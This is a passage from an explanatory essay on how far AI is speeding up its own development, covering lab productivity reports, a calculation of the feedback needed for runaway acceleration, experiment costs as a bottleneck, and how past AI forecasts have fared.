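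Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant acceleration in its own progress in October, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed the unusually strong score of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and organisational investment. But Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, in an interview that The News International reported at the end of November. Google may be a few months behind Anthropic, or faster coding may have shifted the bottleneck to other parts of its research.

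Cunningham and colleagues calculated how strong the feedback would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without any growth in compute or human staff. They estimate that each 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds 0.065 points to Epoch AI's capability index. Assuming that efficiency rises in step with research effort, each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by at least

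1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 15%.

Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain from using models that scored about 16 points higher than those of early 2025. That is about 9% per point, or less if the staff exaggerated. The newer report of a 12-fold gain would be 17% per point over the same 16 points, but models have improved further since, so the gain is spread over more points. Labour is also only part of research. If it counts for half, a 12-fold gain in labour multiplies total research effort by 3.5, or about 8% per point over the same 16 points.

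But averages can hide a recent rise, and the gain per point seems to be growing. In a note on the paper, two of its co-authors at METR (2026) write that they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. The calculation suggests only that AI could not yet sustain such an acceleration without more spending on compute.

Some better methods also work only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability stops rising when compute stops growing, because the new methods need bigger runs than anyone can afford. Anthropic's success with runs below 10^26 FLOP suggests that the extreme case is wrong, but a weaker version could still be true.

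### Does this help where experiments are the limit?

METR measured the doubling on tasks with clear answers. Cunningham and colleagues expect any runaway acceleration to come first in fields with such tasks, including mathematics, software and games, and expect AI to improve slowly at messier work.

Faster AI research would make the computing part of a scientific programme cheaper. In the earlier example of a $30 million budget, the developer spent $12 million on compute and $18 million on experiments. If better methods cut the compute bill to a tenth, the same result would still cost $19.2 million, a saving of just over a third. Experiments would then make up 94% of the bill.

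Better models might also choose experiments more wisely, which could save much more, but nothing in METR's assessment measures that.

A shortage of chips might help laboratories get funding. Robots and furnaces do not need the newest memory or a gigawatt of power, so a developer that cannot buy more chips at a reasonable price may get a better return from experiments. It would still have to accept a slower and less certain payoff.

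### The forecasters and their record

Epoch AI and Whitfill and colleagues both expect growth in compute to slow. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a debate Dwarkesh Patel published in November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. He put the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%.

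Patel, by contrast, now expects faster progress than before. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away or more. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, partly because it advanced so quickly in mathematics. The writer Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended the trend in Anthropic's internal data and found that AI could plausibly be close to fully automating the company's research by the end of 2027. Cotra notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

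Erdil and Patel disagree mostly about how far results from mathematics and programming carry over to other work, and how soon research will run short of chips. Both forecasts could be consistent with AI soon surpassing mathematicians, but they differ on whether it will also surpass metallurgists and doctors within a few years.

Past forecasts give some reason to favour the faster current forecasts. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Todd scored 18 months of predictions and found that nearly everyone had expected too little. Superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events, did worst along with the general public. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies passed $100 billion in July. AI experts were closer but still too slow, and only company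 leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own prediction for the best FrontierMath score by the end of the year was 32%, and models reached 94% by September.

People also underestimated how much AI would help with its own development. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15× to 1.3× in 2026, well below METR's central estimate of 2×. In August 2025, experts gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute, which combines chips with better methods, would triple by 2029, while superforecasters gave it 8%.

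Forecasts of AI spending have erred less consistently in one direction than forecasts of AI ability. Analysts repeatedly underestimated what cloud companies would spend, but Dario Amodei's prediction of ten-billion-dollar training runs appears to have been too high.

Todd's scores also come from 18 months in which chips, money and revenue all grew quickly. Anyone who extended the trends would have done well, even with no idea when they would end. Whitfill and colleagues do not expect the slowdown to start until about 2028, so the record so far cannot show that they are wrong about it. It does suggest that their dates may be too late, especially for software and mathematics. For work that depends on new experiments, a good record on benchmarks and revenue is much weaker evidence for the fast forecasts.
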